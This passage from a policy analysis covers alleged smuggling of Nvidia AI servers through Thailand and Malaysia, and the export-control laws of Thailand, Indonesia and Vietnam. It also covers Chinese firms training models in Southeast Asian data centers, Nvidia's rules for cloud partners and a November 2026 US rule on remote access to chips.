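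The Supermicro indictment, also from March 2026, concerns a much bigger operation. It does not name Thailand and identifies the buyer only as "Company-1", in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say two Supermicro employees and an outside broker told Company-1's executives what to order. According to the indictment, Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China. False documents allegedly listed Company-1 as the end user.

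The $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases in 2024 and 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives only one figure for diverted servers, at least $510 million worth sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the values Malaysian customs put on the servers it seized in 2026, that would be roughly 1,250 to 2,800 servers in about three weeks. The two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport totaled 102 servers.

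All three defendants had pleaded not guilty by May 2026.

### How dummy servers can defeat an inspection

Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 long before the arrests. In October 2024, after the company's orders had grown quickly, they audited it and paused shipments. They briefly paused shipments again in April 2025. For another audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of these replicas over the course of the scheme. A few days after the August audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1.

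The defendants allegedly reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Security cameras recorded the broker and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them between boxes and dummies.

If this is true, an inspector in Johor or Bangkok needs to do more than count the machines and compare the serial numbers on their stickers with the manufacturer's records, because a replica can carry a genuine number. A server is much harder to fake if the inspector switches it on, reads the serial numbers stored in its components and runs a short calculation on its chips. These checks take time and cause some disruption for a legitimate data center whose machines are busy.

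### The Bangkok company

In May 2026, unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Company-1 was OBON, a little-known firm in Bangkok, and that Alibaba was among the final customers (*US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denied any business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, whose listed phone number was disconnected.

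Trade records give some support to the identification. OBON's imports of goods under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply around the time of Supermicro's first pause and rose in April and May 2025, around the time of the alleged $510 million diversion. The rise is weaker evidence than the fall, because the Biden administration's licensing rule was due to apply from May 15, which gave any Thai buyer a reason to import early.

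OBON was also involved in Thailand's national AI program. In May 2024, it announced that it would install Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data center to launch Siam AI, which became the country's first official Nvidia cloud partner. Siam AI's chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, previously ran OBON and is a nephew of former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. Ratanaphon told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI, that Siam AI was not involved in any smuggling, and that it imports chips for its own use. A person familiar with Siam AI's operations said OBON was one of several companies that had supplied it with servers.

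OBON may therefore have had a real domestic customer as well as the alleged Chinese ones. If so, Thai officials would have to trace individual machines, because some of the servers could be running in Bangkok as declared.

### What Thai authorities have said and done

A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg. The main public response came from the Board of Investment, the agency that grants tax breaks to investors. The board said it would work with the Customs Department to keep smugglers from sending chips to China through Thailand. Its statement followed reports about firms operating in the country, which the Thai newspaper The Nation called unconfirmed. The board promised "100% oversight" of electronics imports and exports, closer checks of tariff codes and an end to incentives for businesses that only pass goods through.

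These measures are better suited to catching Chinese goods that exporters relabel as Southeast Asian to avoid US tariffs, which Washington has also complained about since 2025. Checking whether a product was really made in Thailand helps to expose that fraud. It does little to stop someone from unpacking a finished American server, reboxing it and flying it to China, because nobody needs to lie about where it was made. The threat to withdraw tax breaks is also weak against a trader who never applied for any. Closer inspection of outgoing electronics could help, but the board did not announce how many shipments officers would open.

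The board also said Thailand should stay neutral and "align our policies with both the US and China". That is hard to do on AI chips, because American rules forbid many sales that Chinese law allows.

There is no public evidence that Thai officials have visited OBON's warehouses, examined its export declarations or asked Washington for evidence. Thai police or customs may be investigating without saying so. Malaysia's police inquiry had run for well over a year before its home minister described it in detail.

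### Whether Thailand's 2019 act covers AI chips

Thailand's main export control law is the Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Act. It appeared in the Royal Gazette on April 30, 2019, and took effect on January 1, 2020 (The Nation, *Thailand to enforce weapons export controls starting in 2020*, 2019). Like Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act, it carries out UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The Commerce Ministry's Department of Foreign Trade administers it, and customs officers apply it at the border.

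Under section 12, the ministry can require export licenses, make exporters certify the status of their own products, or impose other measures. *Thailand's Strategic Trade Control Regulatory Updates* (Rongratana, 2024), a presentation by a department officer, lists a compulsory control on end use and end users among these other measures.

For years the act had little practical effect. The ministry repeatedly postponed enforcement because the necessary regulations were missing, according to Rajah & Tann's *New Regulation on DUI Control Measure*. The end-use control came first. It lets the department inspect, investigate and suspend an export, re-export, transshipment or transit of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses), according to Rödl's *Export Controls for Dual-Use Items* (2022).

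Thailand's control is narrower than Malaysia's catch-all. Officials need a reasonable doubt about a connection with weapons of mass destruction, so the Thai rule is as hard to apply to an ordinary Chinese AI developer as the Malaysian one is. The goods must also be on one of the ministry's lists, which include a watch list of customs codes that officials examine more closely. *Thailand's Export Control Regime* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, notes that the watch list applies only to the products it names and that their exporters currently have no separate duty to report or obtain a license.

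Thailand began requiring licenses only in 2026. Alvarez & Marsal (2025) reported that the department had identified 1,775 dual-use items in ten categories, numbered 0 to 9. The ministry issued a new control list in May 2026 and, from July 30, required licenses for Category 0, which covers nuclear materials and equipment. Baker McKenzie explained that the ministry started with this category because it would affect Thai businesses least. AI chips and servers fall under Categories 3 (electronics) and 4 (computers), for which exporters did not yet need a license. The department indicated that more categories might follow by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

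Adding those categories might still leave many AI servers uncovered. Thailand based its list largely on the European Union's 2023 edition, which does not use the American total processing performance thresholds. The European entry for computers uses an older measure, "adjusted peak performance", designed for scientific supercomputers. It counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long and multiplies the speed of an ordinary processor by 0.3. An H100 performs about 34 trillion such calculations per second in its standard mode, so a server with eight scores about 82, above the limit of 70. Nvidia's newer B300 is much better at AI work, which uses shorter numbers, but Nvidia cut its 64-bit speed to little more than one trillion calculations per second, so a server with eight scores about 3. If Thailand copied the entry unchanged, its license requirement would cover the older server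 but not the newer one, unless the newer one fell under another entry on the list.

Exporters of goods that need a license must submit technical specifications and a statement in which the end user promises not to use the goods for weapons of mass destruction or re-export them unlawfully. According to PwC Thailand's *Implementation of export control licensing requirement on Dual-Use Items (DUI)* (2026), a license lasts 90 days and covers one shipment to one recipient. The exporter must notify the department before shipping and confirm the export within 30 days afterward. The department may also demand proof that the goods reached the declared user.

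The customs computer system enforces this automatically by flagging the relevant tariff codes and blocking shipments that lack a license, an exemption or a reference number. Exporters of listed goods cannot avoid the requirement by claiming they suspected nothing, as exporters of AI chips might in Malaysia. A smuggler could still enter another product's code, and only an officer who opened the box would notice.

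Thai prosecutors have other laws, but these are awkward to use. The Customs Act of 2017 punishes a misleading declaration with a fine of up to 500,000 baht (about $15,000), which is small compared with the price of a single AI server. Exporting goods in breach of a legal restriction carries up to ten years in prison, but that offense doesn't apply until a restriction covers the chips.

Fraud, the charge Singapore has used, is also harder to bring in Thailand. Prosecutors must show that a deception actually obtained property or a similar benefit. For ordinary fraud, police also generally need a complaint from the victim within three months after the victim learns of the offense and who committed it. In the OBON case, the natural complainant would be Supermicro, whose own employees are accused of arranging the deception.

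Commerce Minister Suphajee Suthumpun presented the licensing scheme as a way to assure partners and investors that Thailand is not a source of uncontrolled dual-use goods, according to The Nation's *Commerce ministry launches ‘licensing’ scheme to control dual-use exports*. The government is not known to have used the act against a shipment of AI chips. Under the rules in force in July 2026, it could have done so only if it suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction.

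### Indonesia's customs and police powers

Indonesia had no general strategic trade law when these cases began. Its separate laws on nuclear energy and chemical weapons are of little use against a shipment of servers, so the inquiry into Megaspeed's subsidiary has to rely on ordinary criminal and customs law. Police confirmed the inquiry after a disputed report of a raid in Jakarta.

Under Indonesia's Customs Law, revised in 2006, exporting goods without a customs declaration carries one to ten years in prison. The same article covers deliberately misstating the type or quantity of exported goods, but only if the state loses export revenue as a result. Indonesia charges export duties mainly on commodities such as palm oil, so a trader who declares AI servers as office computers probably costs the state no export revenue. Prosecutors would have a better chance with the separate offense of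 submitting false or forged customs documents, which carries two to eight years. Exporting servers to Shanghai with an accurate declaration would not break any of these rules.

Indonesia's government could restrict exports of AI chips quickly. The 2014 Trade Law allows the trade minister to ban or restrict exports in the national interest by regulation. In April 2022 the ministry stopped exports of palm oil, one of the country's largest industries, within a week of the president's announcement. Requiring a license for a few server models would be a much smaller intervention. The obstacle is more likely to be political, since the palm oil ban was meant to lower cooking oil prices at home, whereas controls on AI chips would mainly serve American policy.

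Police can also help a foreign investigation, but Indonesia's law on mutual legal assistance lets the government refuse a request about conduct that would not be a crime in Indonesia. The FBI would therefore get help more easily with forged papers or money laundering than with an unlicensed re-export. Indonesia and the United States promised to cooperate on export controls in a joint trade statement in July 2025, but the statement created no offense that police could enforce. None of these powers applies to a Chinese company that openly rents chips in an Indonesian data center.

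### Vietnam's decree of October 2025

Vietnam adopted Decree 259/2025 on strategic trade control on October 10, 2025, effective the same day. It had previously regulated sensitive exports through scattered rules on weapons, chemicals and nuclear materials. The decree covers exports, re-exports, transshipment and transit of weapons and dual-use goods, and the Ministry of Industry and Trade has the leading role. Whether an AI server needs a license depends on the lists of goods made under the decree. As in Thailand, a list modeled on international ones could include some high-performance computers but omit newer AI machines.

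One reason for the decree was Resolution 1540, which Vietnam had long carried out only in part. A more immediate reason was Vietnam's relationship with Washington. In April 2025 President Trump threatened Vietnam with a 46% tariff, and export controls became part of the talks that followed. Vietnam also wanted easier access to American technology. Its leaders had repeatedly asked Washington to remove it from a group of countries that BIS treats as a national security concern, a legacy of the Cold War, and a working export control system strengthened their case.

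Membership of that group probably also explains why the US licensing rule of November 2026 does not name Vietnam. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that the rule requires licenses for the most advanced chips in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, but gives no reason for the choice. When BIS extended its chip controls in October 2023, it included Vietnam's group but not those five countries. If Vietnam was still in the group in November 2026, sellers already needed a license to send advanced chips there. Naming it would have added little, and its omission would not indicate whether Washington trusts Vietnam's enforcement.

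Restricted chips still reached Vietnam under the older requirement. Some of the shipments to China that C4ADS traced between 2023 and 2025 passed through the country. Most of that period came before the decree, so Vietnamese officials may have had no clear offense to investigate. There are no publicly known seizures of AI chips or related prosecutions under the new decree.

### How the three governments compare

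| | Law that covers the chips | Responsible agency | Recorded local case | Cooperation with US checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 2019 act, but no license needed for AI chips as of July 2026 | Department of Foreign Trade, with customs | None known | Unclear. US officials inspected a Company-1 warehouse, but its location and any Thai role are not public |
| Indonesia | No general strategic trade law when the cases began; customs offenses if papers are false | No single agency; customs and police | Police inquiry into Megaspeed's subsidiary | Police confirmed an FBI request |
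| Vietnam | Decree 259/2025, depending on its lists | Ministry of Industry and Trade | None known | None reported |

Indonesia has the weakest law of the three but the only confirmed police inquiry, which suggests that a specific American request can matter more than a statute. No charges have been announced, which may be partly because Indonesian law has no suitable offense.

None of the three governments is known to have refused to act. Showing a refusal would take something like a rejected request for evidence, a blocked inspection or a decision to close a case despite proof of a crime. Thailand's spokesperson declined to comment, which is much weaker evidence, and the public record does not show whether US officials ever asked Thailand to search OBON. They may have preferred not to ask while they were building a case against people at Supermicro, because a Thai search could have warned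 the suspects. The arrests in March 2026 largely removed that reason. Since then, Thailand has had access to a published indictment and, from May, the name of a company in Bangkok. Its silence is therefore harder to explain than Vietnam's, because no comparable allegation against a named company in Vietnam has become public.

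## Foreign companies that train models in Southeast Asian data centers

A foreign company does not need an export permit to rent AI chips in Johor if the chips stay there. It can send in its data, train a model and take the model home. No government in the region is known to require data centers to report which models their customers train.

### Who owns the building, the servers and the model

Several companies usually stand between the owner of a data center and the developer of a model. For example, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. MITI says Speedmatrix brings in its own servers, so if the report is right, Alibaba used the chips without owning any equipment at the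 site. According to TechSpot, Chinese companies in the region typically sign long leases or usage agreements, while the operators keep legal control of the hardware.

The arrangement involves at least two contracts. The server owner leases space with electricity and cooling from the building's owner, then rents computing power to the developer. A reseller or the developer's local subsidiary may sign the rental contract in the developer's place.

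The building's owner knows who its tenant is and how much electricity the tenant uses, but may never learn who the tenant's customers are. The server owner knows who signed and paid for the rental, how many chips it covers and how long it lasts. If the server owner also manages the training software, it can see which jobs are running and how hard each chip is working. In a bare-metal rental, where the customer gets whole machines and installs its own software, the server owner may see little more than temperatures, power use and network traffic. Only the developer is sure to know what data went into the model and what the model can do.

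### Documented cases, 2025 and 2026

The best-described case is in Huang and Lin's Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025). In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, where the engineers planned to build a model and take it back to China.

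They carried the data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. On a 100-megabit connection, 80 terabytes would take about 74 days. According to Slashdot, which quotes the same article, engineers in China spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data and adjusting the training program, since major changes would be hard to make abroad. The company had first used the data center the previous July, reportedly renting through a Singapore subsidiary. In 2025 it reportedly rented through a newly registered Malaysian company, after Nvidia and its resellers had begun to check end users more closely.

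The Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers, each with 72 Blackwell chips (2,304 in total), for about $100 million. The seller, the US-based server maker Aivres, had already found Indosat a customer, the Chinese startup INF Tech, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai.

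A much larger deal became public in March 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was working with the Malaysian cloud company Aolani to get access to 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Aolani was to buy the chips from Aivres for $2.5 billion, although it was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*.

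In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asia (republished in The Irish Times, *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025)). A finished model can run in China on local chips such as Huawei's, so a developer may need the foreign data center only for training.

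The number of chips gives a rough idea of what each customer could train. The estimates below multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed on 16-bit calculations and assume a 90-day training run at 40% of that speed.

| Customer | Reported hardware | Possible training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese developer, Malaysia | About 300 servers | 7 × 10²⁴ operations, if each had eight H100s |
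| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 2 × 10²⁵ operations |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 chips | 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a threshold of 10²⁶, which ByteDance's cluster could pass in about five weeks. Nobody has published what any of these customers trained, and ByteDance may use many of the chips to run its apps outside China.

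### Which uses were lawful under US rules

Before November 2026, companies with a Chinese parent could rent AI chips abroad, even though a 2023 rule required them to get a license to buy the same hardware, as The Edge Singapore explained. ByteDance therefore could not freely buy 36,000 B200s for its own data center in Johor, but Aolani could buy them and rent them to ByteDance.

Nvidia had no objection to the Aolani deal. ByteDance was on neither the Entity List nor the US list of military end users, according to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* in Tom's Hardware. The Indonesian deal also appears to have been lawful, because Indosat was an eligible buyer and INF Tech was only renting.

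In May 2025, BIS warned that a provider might need a license if it knew that a model trained for a Chinese company would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that did not know what its customer was training would rarely know the model's purpose, but it could not safely ignore obvious warning signs.

It is less clear whether the hard-drive case was legal. An ordinary commercial developer could lawfully rent the servers, but the Wall Street Journal noted that layers of intermediaries made it hard to tell whether anyone was breaking US rules. If the Malaysian company existed to hide the real customer, it may have misled the data center or its suppliers. Alibaba's reported use of Speedmatrix's chips would also generally have been lawful at the time, whether or not other Megaspeed servers went to China.

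A bill in the US Congress would apply the export rules for hardware shipments to remote use of US chips, according to Asia Times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed remote access to those chips by regulation in November 2026.

### What host governments make data centers disclose

Malaysian data centers do not have to disclose their end users, but Teoh reported that people in the industry estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half were used only for H100 servers, it could power about 560,000 of the chips, not far below Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The real number must be much lower, because the capacity is also used for ordinary work such as storing video and running online shops. The government does not publish figures that separate AI computing from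 this other work.

MITI's 2025 inquiry into the hard-drive story apparently covered only Malaysian law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*. Malaysia had no rule against renting the servers or training a model on them.

The Malaysian government has some information about data center tenants. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (Mida) checked its records in November 2026 and found that PT Megaspeed International was neither a data center operator nor a tenant in Malaysia, so the US probably listed the company under the wrong country on its Entity List. But a tenant is often not the end user. Mida could know that Speedmatrix occupies part of a building without knowing that Alibaba uses Speedmatrix's chips.

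Mida also said it would advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that the United States had just listed. DayOne, a large data center company, then cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Landlords can easily check tenants against a list of names, but the list does not help when a listed company rents through somebody else. Evicting a tenant may also complicate the investigation, because Malaysian officials will need to track Speedmatrix's servers to the next site if the company has to move them.

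Singapore is introducing much more detailed regulation, but for other reasons. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement from the digital development ministry (MDDI), describes two licenses. The first covers shared and cloud data centers with at least 10 megawatts of computing equipment, and cloud providers that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. These licensees must manage security risks, prepare for disasters and report serious disruptions. The second covers data centers of 3 megawatts or more and sets energy efficiency standards. The ministry lists no duty to identify foreign customers or report training runs.

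The revenue threshold also leaves a gap for businesses like Megaspeed's. A cloud provider could earn billions of dollars from developers in China and still not need the cloud license, because only revenue from users in Singapore counts. The data center would need a license if it were large enough, but its owner may not know what the cloud provider's customers are doing.

Singapore could still use the law to learn more about large AI customers. The government awards new data center capacity selectively, and the bill lets it turn an operator's strategic and economic commitments into license conditions. Officials could ask bidders to commit to keeping records on these customers, then enforce that commitment through the license. Codes of practice will later add many detailed requirements. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* that companies that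 breach the security and continuity requirements can be fined up to S$1 million or 10% of their annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

Thailand's Computer Crime Act requires service providers to keep enough information to identify their users until at least 90 days after the service ends. Officials can demand this information in a criminal investigation, but the act does not require cloud companies to report customers routinely or ask them what models they are training. Lee writes that Thailand froze approvals for new data centers in 2026 while it developed national standards. Those standards could include rules on customer records, although the pressures Lee describes are on electricity, water and land.

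In Indonesia, a 2020 regulation requires private online services, including cloud providers, to register with the government. Police can also obtain subscriber information from them when investigating a sufficiently serious crime. Police could therefore obtain Indosat's contract with INF Tech if they suspected such a crime, but lawful training gives them no reason to request it.

### Nvidia's rules for cloud companies

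Nvidia knows more about some data center customers than the host governments do. A company spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia's field operations, finance and compliance teams evaluate cloud partners before they can receive its products, even if the partners buy through another server maker. Teoh reports that partners must also give Nvidia some information about their own customers.

In July 2026, Nvidia reportedly drew up a list of approved buyers in Asia that left out more than half of its customers there. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*, a company could lose its place if it could not easily explain one of its shareholders. It could reapply, but Nvidia had not published the criteria.

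In early November, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) states that the rule applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. The Financial Times report relied on five unnamed people, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Foreign cloud companies expected the rule to hurt their business, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

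A percentage cap limits how much a provider depends on Chinese customers, but not how large a model any one of them can train. A provider with 100,000 identical chips, all rented out at the same price, could let a single Chinese developer use 49,000 of them, more than the number in ByteDance's planned cluster. A provider with only INF Tech's 2,304 chips could offer a Chinese developer about 1,100. The cap therefore hurts small providers most and might push Chinese developers toward large ones.

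Aolani's case shows how much the exception for existing contracts matters. If it added $2.5 billion of chips for ByteDance to its existing $100 million of hardware, ByteDance would account for about 96% of the total. Under a strict cap, Aolani would need another $2.5 billion of hardware for non-Chinese customers, but it may not have to change anything if it signed with ByteDance before the cap took effect.

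The published reports also do not specify who counts as a Chinese customer. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing developer presumably should, but a provider that checks only the name on the contract might count it as Singaporean. Suppliers' rules also differ. Gigabyte tells its buyers not to rent to Chinese-backed entities at all, while Nvidia reportedly accepts up to 49%.

Nvidia can enforce its rules quickly because cloud companies need its next generation of chips. It can refuse to supply a company without proving an offense in court. But it cannot search a building or force a bank to hand over records, and a company that expects no further deliveries has less reason to cooperate. Because Nvidia makes money by selling chips, it has an interest in cutting off only the customers who would get it into trouble with Washington. A legitimate Malaysian company that loses access to chips has no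 published standard to rely on and no public authority to appeal to.

### Whether AI laws cover training

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the region's first comprehensive AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law covers developers, including those who train models, and classifies AI systems by risk. But its main duties, such as assessing a high-risk system before use and labeling AI-generated content, apply to systems that companies supply or use. A foreign developer that trains a model in Hanoi, downloads it and never offers it in Vietnam would avoid most of these duties.

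Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill could go further. In February 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said it would cover the whole life of an AI system, from "development and training of models" to deployment (Malay Mail (2026)). Under the government's July 10 consultation paper, the bill would apply to systems that companies design, develop or use in Malaysia. According to a summary by Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, including whoever trains the model.

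On that wording, a Chinese or American company that trained a model in Johor would probably be a developer under Malaysian law, even if it released the model elsewhere. The company could argue that it had developed only a model in Malaysia, not an AI system, because the paper defines an AI system as an "actual operative system". That argument seems weak because the bill would also cover early development, but clearer drafting would rule it out.

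What such a developer would have to do is less clear. The paper sorts systems into three tiers:

- The bill would prohibit systems that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm.
- Systems that create a risk of harm without such intent would be high-risk. Their developers and deployers would have to assess risks, keep documents, monitor the system and provide human oversight.
- Systems with no foreseeable material harm would face only light requirements.

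Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) lists the harms as death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty and breach of any written law. A model that could help someone build a weapon might well be high-risk under this test. But neither law firm's summary mentions a threshold of computing power above which a developer must notify the authorities, so officials might not learn of a training run until someone reported an incident. The duty to report incidents would cover near misses as well as actual harm.

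The duties would also fall mainly on developers and deployers. A landlord who supplies electricity is neither, and a cloud company that only rents out bare machines may not be either. The new central AI authority could therefore have power over a foreign developer but no routine way to find out that the developer is in the country. The exemption for systems used only for national defense or security might create another gap, because the summaries do not limit it to Malaysia's own defense.

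The bill is not yet law. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the government expected to introduce it early in 2027. Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo told Parliament in November that Malaysia was also developing an AI safety institute to test systems and assess their risks, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The institute could give officials the expertise to examine a training run, but it would still need access to the developer's records.

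### Separating the customer, the owner and the workload

A regulator that wants to control training in a data center could ask who the customer is, who owns that customer, or what the customer is training, and would need different records to answer each question.

| Question | Useful records | What host governments hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Rental contracts, payments, account details | Malaysia has some records of tenants, but not of their customers. Police in Thailand and Indonesia can demand user information in some criminal cases. Singapore's new licenses include no known duty to report customers |
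| Who owns the customer? | Share registers, declarations of beneficial ownership | Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia collect ownership declarations from locally registered companies. Foreign parent companies are harder to trace |
| What is it training? | Chip use, software logs, training plans, safety tests | No routine records are publicly known in any of the region's host countries |

Identifying the customer should be the easiest part, because the server owner needs a name on the contract and somebody has to pay. But that name may be useless if it belongs to a company that exists only to sign the contract.

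Ownership records can help officials identify who is behind a company. Since 2024, Malaysian companies have had to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the national company registry. The company that reportedly rented servers for the Chinese engineers in 2025 should therefore have done so. Filing a false report would be an offense under Malaysian law, even though the training was not. If the company's parent is registered offshore, officials may need help from a foreign registry to verify the report.

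Regulators can learn little about a model from who owns the company training it. A Chinese-owned company may be training a translation system, while a locally owned laboratory may be training a model that can find weaknesses in power grids. American export controls focus on ownership because Washington wants to limit China's access to computing power. A government worried about dangerous models in general would need to know what each company is training.

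Some of that information is fairly easy to collect, because every cloud company records how many chips each customer rents and for how long in order to bill them. An official can use those figures to calculate the most computation a customer could have used to train a model. If the result is 10²³ operations, the customer could not have trained a model near the European or Californian thresholds at that site, and the official doesn't need to investigate further.

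A high total is harder to interpret because the customer may have used the chips for months to answer users' questions rather than to train a model. Power and network records can help distinguish the two uses. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data and work at a fairly steady rate for weeks, while demand from users tends to rise and fall during the day. A determined developer could disguise the pattern or divide the work among several providers. Even a perfect record of chip use would not show what the finished model could do, because assessing its abilities requires access to the model or to the developer's tests.

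### A developer that moves to avoid safety rules

Suppose a European country required developers to test large models for dangerous capabilities during training, but applied the rule only to data centers within its borders. A developer based in that country could rent 36,000 B200s in Johor under its real name and train without the tests.

None of the current checks would stop the developer. The US controls on renting chips apply to Chinese customers. Nvidia would count the developer toward the non-Chinese 51%, so a cloud company with many Chinese customers might especially want its business. Malaysian customs officers would have no outgoing chips to inspect, and the developer would not have lied to anyone. Malaysia's proposed AI law might apply, but only if it passed in roughly its present form and officials learned of the training run.

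The home government could largely solve the problem by regulating the company wherever it trains. The EU's AI Act partly does this already, because its duties apply to general-purpose models that developers place on the European market, wherever they trained them. The Act does less about models that a developer trains abroad and keeps for its own use. Even if a rule covered the company's foreign training, the home government would need evidence of what happened in Johor to enforce it.

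The cloud company's invoices would contain much of that evidence. Malaysia could demand them more easily if it were investigating a Malaysian offense, but skipping another country's safety tests is not one. Malaysia could cooperate voluntarily, or the cloud company could hand over the invoices itself if its contract allowed this.

A host government could get the basic facts earlier by making cloud companies report any customer whose chip use passed a set threshold, along with the customer's beneficial owner and the stated purpose of the work. In January 2024, BIS proposed a similar rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Malaysia would learn from such a report that the European developer was using chips in the country and roughly how large a model it could train. Malaysia would have to require its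 own tests to find out whether the model was dangerous.

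## The US rule of November 2026 and the region's response

Since November 19, 2026, US rules have required chip suppliers and data center operators to find out whether Chinese companies are behind the customers who rent AI chips. Most Southeast Asian governments do not ask this. The requirement is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

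The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's licensing officers will therefore have to interpret a text that other officials drafted. They will also have to get used to the term "super intelligence", which a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence" in such documents.

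### The two license requirements

| | Chips going to the five countries | Data centers with Chinese customers |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | Worldwide |
| When a supplier needs a license | When it sends advanced chips to one of these countries or transfers them within it | When it knows that the data center will supply these customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP |
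| Main exception | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if someone files the required reports | Commercial recommender systems |

BIS chose the five countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, so the requirement may soon extend to any new country that smugglers move to. The rule also restores older license requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster. One is the national security group to which Vietnam has long belonged.

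The US license requirement covers transfers within a country as well as shipments to it. A Johor data center that sells its H100 servers to another Malaysian company now generally needs a US license. Malaysia's permit requirement does not apply to such a sale.

The exception for American companies favors cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google, which can keep bringing chips into Malaysia without a license, while local competitors such as YTL and Aolani have to apply for one. Stan wrote that the exempt companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster wrote that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. Morrison Foerster is probably right, since it was analyzing the provisions for clients who have to comply with them.

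Under BIS's wording, the exception applies only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud company could therefore bring 5,000 chips into Johor without a license but would need one if it planned to rent most of them to ByteDance.

The second requirement concerns customers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. Of these customers, only Chinese companies are known to rent large numbers of chips in Southeast Asia. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it has not ruled out large rentals to Chinese companies.

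A supplier needs this license only if it has "knowledge" of the data center's customers, but US export regulations define knowledge broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker therefore could not safely sell Aolani $2.5 billion worth of chips without asking who would use them.

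The control also covers indirect access. Suppose a supplier learns that Speedmatrix will buy 5,000 chips and rent them to a reseller whose only customer is Alibaba. The supplier needs a license even though neither contract names Alibaba. Suppliers also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content, so the control still applies if the chips are built into a Taiwanese server.

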